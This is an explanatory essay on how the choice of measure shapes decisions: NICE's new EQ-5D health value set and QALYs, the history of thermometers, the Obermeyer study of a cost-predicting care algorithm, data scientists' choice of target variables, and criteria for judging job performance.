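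NICE also gives extra weight to treatments for severe conditions, multiplying the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 if patients would otherwise lose enough future QALYs. The new values can change which multiplier applies. NICE's *Modular update* (2026), its assessment of the effects on equality, reports that this happened in only 2 of 57 past decisions, though 18 of the 57 were chosen because they were close to a cut-off or past one. In both cases, one of them a treatment for advanced bowel cancer, the multiplier fell from 1.7 to 1.2, which by itself reduces the weighted gain by 29 per cent. Even if the bowel cancer drug's unweighted gain rose by the cancer average of 12.5 per cent, its weighted gain would still fall by about 21 per cent.

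### Why some states changed places

The new value set also changed the order of some states. Biz and colleagues compared each of the 243 three-level states with its closest five-level equivalent and found many pairs of states whose order reversed under the new set. They attribute this to differences in the participants, the way researchers obtained the values and the statistical models.

Ruth and Tom illustrate how a model can do this. Their closest five-level profiles are 33331 and 11115. In the 2018 value set for England, which NICE rejected, Ruth's deductions are 0.076, 0.080, 0.063 and 0.084, so she scores 0.697. Tom's only deduction is 0.289, so he scores 0.711 and now ranks above her.

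The main reason is that the 2018 set has no extra deduction for having an extreme problem. Nor does the 2026 set, as ISPOR describes it. The old set deducts an extra 0.269 from 211 of the 243 health states, and all but one of those have values below 0.5. Dolan included this deduction to fit what people had said in 1993. But those people were valuing a questionnaire with nothing between "some" and "extreme", which may have made the step to the worst level seem especially large.

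### New preferences or new methods

NICE describes the new value set as a more accurate picture of what matters to people today. British preferences have probably changed since 1993. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, reports that anxiety or depression and usual activities now carry relatively more weight, and mobility and self-care relatively less. Pain remains the biggest concern. But OHE warns that changes to the questionnaire and the interviews may explain some of the shift.

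For example, the worst level for mobility used to be "confined to bed" and is now "unable to walk about", which describes many people who use a wheelchair and lead active lives. People might deduct less for the new level even if their opinion of being confined to bed hasn't changed.

The calculation for states worse than death has changed too. In 1993, participants compared immediate death with 10 − x years in the state followed by x years in full health. If the two were equally good, then

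(10 − x)v + x = 0, so v = −x / (10 − x).

With x at 9.75 years, this gives −39, and a few such answers would have dominated the average. The researchers therefore rescaled negative values to −x / 10. Someone for whom a year in the state is exactly as bad as a healthy year is good has a v of −1. In 1993 that person would have chosen x = 5, and the researchers would have recorded −0.5. The new interview would give −1. The worst state has almost the same value in both sets (−0.594 in the old and −0.567 in the new), but the two numbers come from different calculations, so their similarity doesn't show that people's views of the state stayed the same.

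The two five-level sets also suggest that methods matter a lot. They use the same questionnaire, yet the worst state is worth −0.285 in the 2018 set and −0.567 in the 2026 set. The public's view of extreme illness probably did not change that much in eight years.

To isolate the effect of changing preferences, researchers would have to repeat the old interviews with the old questionnaire and the old model. Nobody seems to have done this in Britain. NICE cites studies from other countries that found substantial changes in values over time, so some of the British change probably reflects a real change in preferences. But independent reviewers checked the data for the new set at several stages, so NICE's case for it is stronger on methods than on how much preferences have changed.

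People's answers also depend on how interviewers frame the question. In time trade-off, interviewers ask people what they would want for themselves. OHE points out that when researchers instead ask how the health service should spend its money on people near the end of life, many prefer improving quality of life to extending it. The new value set, by contrast, favours drugs that extend life. People can be sincere in both answers, and NICE has to decide which question to put to the public.

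### Whether health can be measured or only valued

Daniel Hausman's objection to treating overall health as a quantity comes from his book *Valuing Health*, where he argues roughly as follows:

1. Health has many dimensions, and people can be better off on one and worse off on another.
2. Apart from cases like dominance, there is no fact about which of two such people is healthier overall.
3. People can still judge which condition is worse to have.
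4. So a single number for health can represent how good or bad a condition is, but not a quantity of health.

The difference matters because how bad a condition is depends on the person's life. A stiff finger is a minor nuisance to a postal worker, but the same stiffness might end a pianist's career.

Health economists can accept most of this. NICE needs to know how much good a treatment does, and a measure of value may be what it needs for that. But economists would have to stop describing a value set as more or less accurate about health itself, and say whose values it contains and why those are the right ones. Hausman doubts that preference surveys can supply the right values, since participants may know little about the conditions and have only a few minutes to think. Rowen and colleagues let participants withdraw answers they regretted, but this would have taught them little about living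 in 10 different health states.

### Disagreement behind the average

A value set averages people's valuations, so it can hide how much they disagree. Suppose three people value Ruth's and Tom's states. Two of them give Tom's state 0.6 and Ruth's 0.5. The third has been severely depressed and gives Tom's state −0.2 and Ruth's 0.6. The averages are 0.33 for Tom and 0.53 for Ruth, so Ruth's state ranks higher even though two of the three people think Tom's is better. People who give very low values have a large effect on such averages, because the scale goes down to −1.

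Researchers normally can't see this happening for individuals, because each participant gives only 10 answers, too few to work out that person's own value set. Schneider and colleagues have developed an online tool that aims to estimate a complete value set for each person, so that researchers can study the disagreement as well as the average.

One reply is that a public service must settle on one set of values, and an average at least takes account of everybody. Patients and doctors can still choose between the available treatments according to the patient's own values. But that choice helps little if a patient has unusual values and NICE has turned down the one drug that would help with what bothers them most.

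### The disability objection

Suppose two people will die without a treatment that would give each of them 10 more years. One would spend those years in full health and gain 10 QALYs. The other, who has a permanent disability and Ruth's profile, would gain 5.87. If the treatment has the same price for both, saving the disabled person costs 1.7 times as much per QALY.

The chapter "The QALY is ableist" in Schneider's *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health* focuses on states rated worse than death, which have negative values. About a third of the states in the old value set are negative. Someone with some problems in walking, washing and usual activities, extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression (22233) has a value of −0.181. Keeping that person alive for 10 more years would count as a loss of 1.81 QALYs, even if the treatment were free and the patient desperately wanted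 it. The value comes from the general public, and people who live with a condition often rate it much higher than outsiders do.

American law reflects this objection. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover. A 2024 rule bars organisations funded by the federal health department from denying or limiting care for disabled people by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. The rule still allows some uses of QALYs, such as comparing treatments that only improve quality of life.

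Defenders of the QALY reply that a low value for a condition also makes treating it more worthwhile. If a state has a value of v, then

- 10 more years of life in that state gain 10v QALYs;
- 10 years of full health instead of that state gain 10(1 − v) QALYs.

The two gains always add up to 10, so a change in v that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. If NICE used patients' own values, which are higher, it would give more credit for extending disabled people's lives and less for improving them.

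The new British value set raises the value of most health states, which reduces the discount on extending many disabled people's lives. But NICE's equality assessment concludes that the change is likely to disproportionately disadvantage disabled people whose treatments don't extend life, and acknowledges that this could be indirect discrimination. The groups it identifies include people with multiple sclerosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy. People with cancer, which also counts as a disability in British law, are likely to benefit. NICE plans to brief its committees about the problem and remind them that they can be flexible about the threshold when a treatment reduces health inequalities.

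Another option is to count every added year of life the same, whatever the patient's condition. This would remove the discount on extending disabled people's lives, but it would give a drug no extra credit for also making the added years more comfortable. The disability objection seems strongest against negative values, because telling patients who want to live that their survival counts as harm is harder to defend than saying that one treatment does less good than another.

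### The case for a common unit

NICE's best argument for the QALY is that all treatments compete for one budget. Money spent on a new cancer drug can't also pay for physiotherapy or migraine treatment, so someone has to compare benefits of very different kinds. If NICE used a separate measure for each disease, it could find the best cancer drug and the best migraine drug, but it couldn't tell whether either was worth what other patients would lose if NICE funded it.

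A common unit also helps critics of NICE's own thresholds. Edwards (2026), in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision*, argues against a deal with the United States that would cost the NHS around £3 billion, mostly in higher prices for branded medicines. She cites research from York University estimating that the same money spent on prevention could produce 618,000 QALYs, at about £4,900 each. She says this is around three times what treatment could achieve. Without QALYs or a similar measure, it would be hard to compare a stop-smoking service with a new medicine.

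Comparing QALYs also requires everyone to use the same weights, which won't happen for some years. Under the plan NICE put out for consultation in April, the new value set would apply only to evaluations that start after the change, and NICE would not reopen old recommendations just to update the values. The QALYs for a drug approved in 2025 and for a rival that NICE starts to assess in 2027 would then be based on different value sets.

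NICE needs a common unit to compare treatments, but that need doesn't determine which weights it should use. Suppose a cancer drug and a migraine drug each cost £28,000 per QALY under the old value set. With the average changes that Biz and colleagues found, the cancer drug would cost about £24,900 per QALY and the migraine drug about £45,200. NICE could compare the two drugs using either set, but the migraine drug looks far too expensive only under the new one.

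## Why several measures can fit the same concept: choosing what an algorithm predicts

NICE had to choose between two sets of weights for the same health questions. A hospital that wants software to identify patients who need extra care must first choose a target variable for the software to predict. Its files contain bills, diagnoses and test results, but no entry for "health need", and several of the available variables will look reasonable.

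The concept and the data don't settle which one to pick, for these reasons:

1. People who agree that extra care should go to those in need can mean different things by need. They might mean how ill a patient is, how much care the patient will use, or how much extra care would help.
2. Each reading allows several measures. A hospital could judge how ill someone is by their number of chronic conditions, their blood tests or their answers to the EQ-5D.
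3. These measures rank patients differently.
4. Data can show how well one measure predicts another, but not which reading of need the hospital ought to adopt.
5. Agreement between measures doesn't settle it either, because measures that agree may share a flaw.

COMPAS and other risk scores based on arrests probably have the problem in the last step, and a little arithmetic shows how misleading agreement can be. Suppose N is a patient's need and A is how easily the patient can get to a doctor. A hospital has three measures:

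cost = N + A + e₁
number of visits = N + A + e₂
a nurse's assessment at the patient's home = N + e₃

The e terms are random errors. If the terms on the right-hand side are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a variance of 1 except e₃, which has a variance of 2, then all three measures have a correlation of 0.58 with need. But cost and visits have a correlation of 0.67 with each other and only 0.33 with the nurse's assessment. Anyone who trusted the majority would therefore discard the nurse's assessment, even though it is the only measure that isn't lower for a patient who lives two hours from the clinic.

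A hospital can rule out many plausible measures of need by saying exactly what the extra care is supposed to achieve, but it will usually be left with more than one.

### How temperature got past the problem

Thermometers once presented a similar difficulty. Their makers marked the freezing point of water as 0 and its boiling point as 100, then divided the distance between the marks into equal steps. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a 2004 book of the same name by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, gives readings for three liquids in the same conditions:

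| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

A liquid thermometer with evenly spaced degrees is accurate only if its liquid expands evenly as it warms, but checking that requires already knowing the temperature. Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. People infer a quantity X from something they can observe, Y, using a law X = f(Y), but they can't test the law without another way of finding X.

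In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this problem by mixing hot and cold water and calculating how warm the mixture should be. On a scale where water boils at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. Mercury looked most accurate, but De Luc had assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, which the chemist John Dalton disputed in 1808.

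Henri Victor Regnault, whose results date from 1847, required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test because the kind of glass affected the reading. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 354.0 and another read 360.5. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340. Regnault could therefore prefer air at high temperatures without relying on any theory of heat.

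His test could easily have failed to pick a single type of thermometer, because two types might each have been perfectly consistent and still have disagreed. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* adds that scientists also had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

Hasok Chang uses the term epistemic iteration for a process in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and can correct it. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, mentions caves, which feel colder in summer than in winter but are actually warmer. People first checked thermometers against their sense of touch, and in this case they can use a thermometer to correct it.

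The two philosophers disagree about what this success proves. Hasok Chang thinks later thermometers are better by standards that scientists developed along the way, and that nobody can compare a reading with temperature itself. Isaac thinks that when methods with different theoretical assumptions give the same number, the number reflects something in the world. His main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the random jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan got a similar value from the charge of the electron, in an experiment where the jiggling was only a source of error. A flaw in one method is very unlikely to have produced the same wrong answer in the other.

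Health need is harder to reduce to a single measure than temperature is. Regnault could assume that a body has one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers differed, at least one was wrong. But a patient can be gravely ill and gain very little from an extra nurse, so measures of need based on illness and on likely benefit could differ without either being wrong. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* makes the related point that the meaning of quality of life, unlike that of temperature, cannot be standardised.

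The usual measures of need also lack the independence that impressed Isaac, because bills, visits and diagnoses all depend on the patient reaching a doctor. Cost would do rather well on Regnault's test, but that would show only that it is reliable, as the three-year salary average was.

### Why a high correlation isn't enough

Even when a hospital's candidate labels are highly correlated, the choice between them can matter if the hospital has places for only a few of its patients. The choice is less likely to matter much if the hospital plans to divide its patients into two halves.

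Suppose two labels both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. If a patient scores x on the first label, their score on the second is

y = 0.8x + 0.6z

where z is a random number from the same bell curve. A programme that takes the top 3 per cent has a cut-off of about 1.88. A patient who only just gets in on the first label has an expected score of 1.50 on the second, and about a 27 per cent chance of getting in on that one too. Someone who scores 3 on the first label has about an 81 per cent chance. Averaged over everybody above the cut-off, the chance is about 45 per cent.

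In a hospital with 10,000 patients and 300 places, about 135 patients would get a place whichever label the hospital used. The other 165 places would go to different people depending on the label. If the hospital selected the top half of its patients instead, the lists produced by the two labels would overlap by almost 80 per cent. Even if the correlation between the labels rose to 0.9, the lists for the top 3 per cent would overlap by only about 60 per cent.

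Real medical costs are much more lopsided than a bell curve, so these percentages only illustrate the problem. But the choice of label, like the choice of weights, matters most near the top of the list.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known example comes from American hospitals. Their "high-risk care management" programmes give patients with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their doctors. This is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide whom to consider. Health systems and insurers applied this kind of software to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

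In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and data on what then happened to the patients, which outside researchers rarely get. Their main sample, from 2013 to 2015, was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was at or above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

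The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, along with facts such as age and sex. It didn't use race. It predicted each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. Researchers call a score calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome, regardless of group. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059, so an auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong.

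The results were very different for health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Test results and vital signs also indicated that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score.

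The two findings fit together because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients can find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, even with insurance. Some doctors treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients trust doctors less.

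Black patients in the sample had average costs about 12 per cent higher than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540), but they had 58 per cent more chronic conditions (1.9 against 1.2). Comparing costs alone would have hidden the problem, because an algorithm that predicts cost might seem to favour Black patients.

The algorithm already predicted cost accurately. Making it more accurate would not have helped, because its predictions would have reproduced more closely the gap between what hospitals spent and how ill people were.

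To show the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a change in who qualified. They took the White patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients nearest the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

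Many accounts of the study quote that last figure, which measures how far the cost score departed from one standard of equal treatment. It does not show what a fair algorithm would achieve, though it is easy to misread that way. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance, and it never gave a place to a sicker White patient from below the cut-off. The results for algorithms that someone could have used are less dramatic.

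### The same patients under other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues built three such algorithms. They trained each in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each algorithm ranked highest.

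| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, and all three did reasonably well on the other outcomes. Their predictions were highly correlated. Yet the Black share of the selected group nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

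The paper's emphasis on the algorithms' similar performance is fair for avoidable costs, where the cost and illness labels differ by half a percentage point. For total costs, switching to the illness label reduces the spending accounted for by the selected group by about a quarter. A finance director might not consider that small, though a doctor might reply that the same switch captures 41 per cent more illness.

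Doctors, rather than the score alone, determined whether many of the patients were enrolled, but this made little difference to the share who were Black. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked patients at random from among those with similar scores, and 29.2 per cent if it had enrolled the same number of people based on their predicted chronic conditions. The doctors saw extra information about each patient, but only for patients whose files had been sent to them on the basis of the algorithm's scores.

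### Arguments for cost and against counting diagnoses

The developer had sensible reasons for predicting cost. Insurers record costs for every patient in the same units, and the programme existed partly to save money. According to Government Technology, the contracts behind the programme make hospitals and doctors bear some of the financial risk of their patients' care. A hospital with such a contract has good reason to want to know which patients will be expensive. Cost was also the industry's standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

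But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management programmes mainly prevent sudden crises that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on things like primary care and help at home. If a programme saves money by preventing these crises, avoidable cost is a better label than total cost, even for a hospital that cares only about its budget.

The number of chronic conditions is also a flawed measure, because it counts an underactive thyroid controlled by a daily pill the same as heart failure. In the study, the cost gap between Black and White patients with the same number of conditions was $1,801, but it shrank to $1,144 between patients with the same specific conditions. Over a third of the gap therefore came from differences in which illnesses people had, which the count ignores.

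A count of diagnoses also leaves out any illness that no doctor has diagnosed. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.31 a year against 4.94, despite being sicker, so doctors had fewer routine chances to notice new illnesses. If that led to missed diagnoses, the true difference in health was larger than reported, and an algorithm that predicts diagnoses would still underestimate Black patients' needs, as one that predicts cost does, though probably to a different degree.

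The test results are important to the argument because a blood sugar reading doesn't depend on how a doctor filled in a diagnosis code, although it does depend on the patient being tested. The readings and the diagnosis counts could be wrong in partly different ways, and both showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. This is a modest version of the agreement between independent methods that persuades Isaac, and it makes a strong case against the cost label.

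The study doesn't show which label was right. All three labels rest on the assumption, which the study acknowledges, that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme. To test that, a hospital would have to enrol some patients at random and compare them with similar patients it left out. It would still have to choose an outcome to compare, such as survival, days in hospital or the patients' own reports of their health.

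### What happened after the study

The researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients from its national data and got the same result. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then kept the software and its inputs the same but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

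That was a large improvement for a simple change, but the percentage slightly overstates it. The new label included a measure of health, which NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by the foundation that funded the study, describes as the number of chronic illnesses a patient would probably have. The researchers then judged the result by the number of chronic illnesses. A test based on blood pressure or later hospital stays might have shown a smaller or larger gain.

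News reports identified the software as Impact Pro, from the UnitedHealth subsidiary Optum. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, New York's regulators wrote to the company in 2019 and told it to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study's findings. The researchers offered other organisations free help removing bias from health care algorithms. Obermeyer told Scientific American that he hoped developers would run basic audits before their products affected real patients.

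In 2024, the US health department issued rules requiring hospitals and insurers that receive its money to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient care tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. Checking the inputs for race would not have flagged Impact Pro, because the developer had left race out and the bias came from the label the algorithm was trained to predict.

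### How data teams arrive at a target

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe choosing a label as a gradual process, though accounts like this can make it sound like a single bad decision. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company and observed a project at one of its subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp.

CarCorp collected details from people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold those details to car dealers as "leads". Its managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them, but staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether a particular dealer could finance the person.

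CarCorp had processed almost two million leads that year, but few dealers reported which applicants they had approved, so the data scientists couldn't predict dealers' decisions. They used credit scores instead, which the company had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges such as 476–525. Market research and "word-of-mouth business wisdom" suggested that dealers rarely approved anyone with a score below 500, so the data scientists defined a good lead as a person with a credit score above 500.

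Many of the leads were in the 476–525 range, which straddles the line, and the best models were only slightly better than chance at telling which side a lead was on. The team tried free tax data without success. It considered buying better data but couldn't tell whether it would help without buying it first. Two months later the company halted the project.

Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. Credit score stood for dealers' decisions, which stood for the ability to get finance, which stood for quality. Correlation can fall quickly along such a chain. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, and credit score were related to quality only through those links, the correlation between credit score and quality would be only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

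Each step was a sensible response to a practical obstacle, but each changed what the project was about. By the end, one business analyst blamed the failure on the difficulty of distinguishing different kinds of bad credit, a task nobody had set out to do. The staff's definitions of quality also left out whether the loan would be good for the borrower. That is unsurprising, since the dealers were the paying customers, but it shows that people can choose one meaning of quality over another without debating it.

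Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, looked for similar behaviour beyond CarCorp by interviewing fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. Bricolage is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is at hand. The data scientists usually had the data already and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough, whereas the method in measurement textbooks is to define a concept and then collect data to fit it.

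They weighed five criteria. One was validity, and the others were how accurately a model could predict the target, how simple the target was to explain and maintain, what resources it required, and whether it would work in other places. When a target did badly on one of these, they used one of five strategies:

| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reuses a target from earlier projects | Predicting whether a student's college grade average will exceed 3.0 |
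| Composing | Combines several outcomes into one target | Treating the gap between a student's grades and test scores as "work ethic" |
| Swapping | Replaces the target with a different outcome | Predicting kidney problems instead of heart problems in people with diabetes |
| Bridging | Predicts a cheap substitute and checks it against a better measure | Using performance in an early software lesson to stand for reading ability |
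| Refining | Adjusts the definition of the target | Revising the rules for which animals have a disease, with a vet's help, 20 to 30 times |

CarCorp swapped one target for another when it moved from predicting dealers' decisions to predicting credit scores. The data scientist in the diabetes example, who wanted to predict "health complications", found heart problems too hard to predict and switched to kidney problems. These were easier partly because the model's inputs included blood measurements closely related to how the target was defined. The data scientist accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

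Combining outcomes can bring a target closer to the concept, but it makes the target harder to defend. One data scientist used several outcomes to measure students' "engagement" with educational software. When the model showed that a new feature hadn't improved engagement, the engineers and product managers doubted the model. The data scientist went back to a single outcome because these colleagues trusted it as hard data, though their trust didn't make it a more valid measure of engagement.

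The interviews also suggest that data scientists tend to sacrifice validity when it conflicts with other criteria. Several had fixed minimum standards for predictive accuracy, and one dropped any project whose model scored below 0.7 on a common measure of it. They were more flexible about validity. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because accuracy comes as a single figure, while validity requires several kinds of evidence.

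A target that is easy to predict therefore has an advantage that may have nothing to do with the concept. This probably helps to explain why health care cost is a popular target. But the researchers interviewed fifteen people, whom they found through their own professional networks, so the interviews can't show how common the pattern is. They also include a counterexample, a data scientist who abandoned an accurate model for predicting coeliac disease after realising that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, so the model might not work for everyone else.

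### Which patients the choice affects

A hospital with several defensible targets to predict can at least find out which patients' treatment depends on the choice. Two models can predict the same target almost equally well and still disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to models that predict different targets.

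They start with a separate prediction for each label, put the predictions on a common scale and take a weighted average:

score = α₁ × (predicted cost) + α₂ × (predicted avoidable cost) + α₃ × (predicted chronic conditions)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Using a single label is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. A patient's result is ambiguous if some weights would give them a place and others wouldn't, and stable otherwise.

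A small invented example with two labels and two places shows how this works:

| Patient | Predicted cost | Predicted chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Omar | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Pia | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Nora gets a place whatever the weights are, because she dominates Pia. The other place goes to Omar if cost has a weight of more than about 0.45, and otherwise to Pia. The hospital can justify choosing Nora without defending its weights, but if it rejects Pia, it has to defend the weight it gave to cost.

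With thousands of patients and three labels, nobody can check every set of weights by hand, so Watson-Daniels and colleagues use an optimisation program to find the best and worst rank that each patient could get. They applied it to part of the artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released to imitate the real patients. Nearly 5 per cent of patients had ambiguous results when the weights on the three labels could vary. When the researchers instead kept one label and allowed slightly less accurate models, the figure was just over 2 per cent for total cost and just over 1 per cent for chronic conditions. (The paper defines the single-label figures as shares of the selected patients only, so the comparison is rough.)

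The five per cent affected are near the top of the ranking, because most patients in such a dataset are healthy enough that no label would select them. When the programme had places for 10 per cent of patients, a little more than half of those it selected were the same under all weights. The remaining places depended on the choice of weights, which a hospital might never have discussed.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues searched for the weights on three outcomes that would select the most Black patients, and found 0.05 for total cost, 0 for avoidable cost and 0.95 for chronic conditions. The patients selected this way still accounted for a reasonable share of each outcome. A hospital could use such a search to reduce a disparity with little loss, but a less scrupulous one could use it to increase the disparity and defend the result by saying that every label it considered was reasonable.

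They also suggest looking at the share of selected patients who are stable. If that share is very low, the hospital should think harder about what it wants to predict, or whether to use a predictive model at all. Few data teams seem likely to have tools to help with these decisions, since Guerdan and colleagues, writing two years later, knew of only two systems designed specifically to help people construct a target variable.

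The method can only compare the labels people include. Someone who is seriously ill but hasn't seen a doctor for years will probably have low predicted costs and few predicted diagnoses, so no set of weights is likely to give them a place, and the method would classify the hospital's decision about them as stable.

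## One score for a job applicant

Employers never find out how the people they rejected would have done in the job. Hospitals similarly know little about patients who rarely see a doctor. Software meant to pick out good employees can be trained only on people the firm has already hired, and the firm must first decide which of them turned out well.

Suppose a firm looks up two payroll clerks who started on the same day three years ago:

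| | Greta | Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's last rating, out of 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Files handled per week | 90 | 120 |
| Time with the firm | Left after two years | Still there |
| Promotions | 1 | 0 |
| New colleagues trained | 6 | 0 |

Greta did better on three rows and Hugh on two, but every row is open to doubt. Hugh may handle more files because his clients are simpler. Greta may have left because a competitor noticed how good she was. Her supervisor probably had a say in her promotion, so the first and fourth rows may record one person's opinion twice.

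### The criterion problem

Personnel psychologists call the outcome that a selection method is supposed to predict the criterion. When a firm trains a hiring algorithm, the criterion becomes the target variable. Choosing one is difficult, and Gottfredson traces this "criterion problem" in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* (1991). Early in the twentieth century, employers wanted fewer accidents and less staff turnover, so they knew what to predict and needed only the tests. By mid-century, after hundreds of studies, it was becoming clear that researchers had taken far more care over the tests than over the outcomes. In 1957 the psychologist Robert Wherry summed up the field as "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very carefully".

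In 1949 Thorndike defined the "ultimate criterion" as "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection ...", a definition quoted in the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991). No personnel record shows how fully someone meets that goal, so firms use proxies. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching guide from the American society for work psychologists, lists four ways a criterion can go wrong. It can leave out something important, as the number of files leaves out Greta's training of colleagues. It can include something irrelevant, such as how simple Hugh's clients are. Its units can be unequal, as with the interview grades, and whoever combines its parts can give them the wrong weights.

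The last fault assumes that there are right weights, and the choice of weights can change which test looks best. Murphy and Shiarella (1997), in *Implications of the multidimensional nature of job performance*, used simulations to study how well ability and personality tests predict performance when performance combines several measures. A small version with invented figures shows why this matters. An ability test has a correlation of 0.5 with output and 0.1 with helping colleagues. A conscientiousness test has correlations of 0.2 and 0.4, and output and helping have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. If the firm gives output a weight of w₁ and helping a weight of w₂, a test's correlation with the total is

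r = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ × 0.3)

where r₁ and r₂ are its correlations with output and helping.

| What the firm values | Ability test | Conscientiousness test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% output, 20% helping | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 20% output, 80% helping | 0.20 | 0.41 |

A psychologist can calculate either row, but can't tell the firm which one it should want.

Choosing a narrower concept still leaves many possible measures. When the US military wanted to measure only technical proficiency, it developed at least 16 types of measure, including work samples, computer simulations and several kinds of rating. Gottfredson expects even measures designed for the same purpose to capture somewhat different things, and concludes that the choice between them ultimately depends on how highly an organisation values each kind of performance.

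### How far supervisors agree

Most hiring research uses supervisors' ratings. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996) combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same person's overall performance. Shen (2014) lists other estimates, ranging from 0.45 to 0.60. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) used 132 samples and found a correlation of 0.65 overall, 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for everyone else. It advises against using one figure for all jobs.

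These correlations are modest. If ratings follow a bell curve and one supervisor puts a clerk in the top half of the staff, the chance that a second supervisor does the same is about 67 per cent with a correlation of 0.52 and 73 per cent with 0.65, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since two supervisors can see different parts of someone's work.

Random disagreement among raters harms a hiring formula less than it harms the people rated. Gottfredson points out that, with a large enough sample, noisy ratings shrink all the formula's weights by the same proportion, so it still picks the same applicants. But if Greta's pay depends on one supervisor's opinion, a random error in that opinion can change her pay.

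Agreement between supervisors is also limited as evidence, because two supervisors who share a bias will tend to agree. SIOP notes that supervisors' ratings are influenced by whether they like the employee, what they expected of the employee and whether the two share an ethnicity.

### How well selection methods predict ratings

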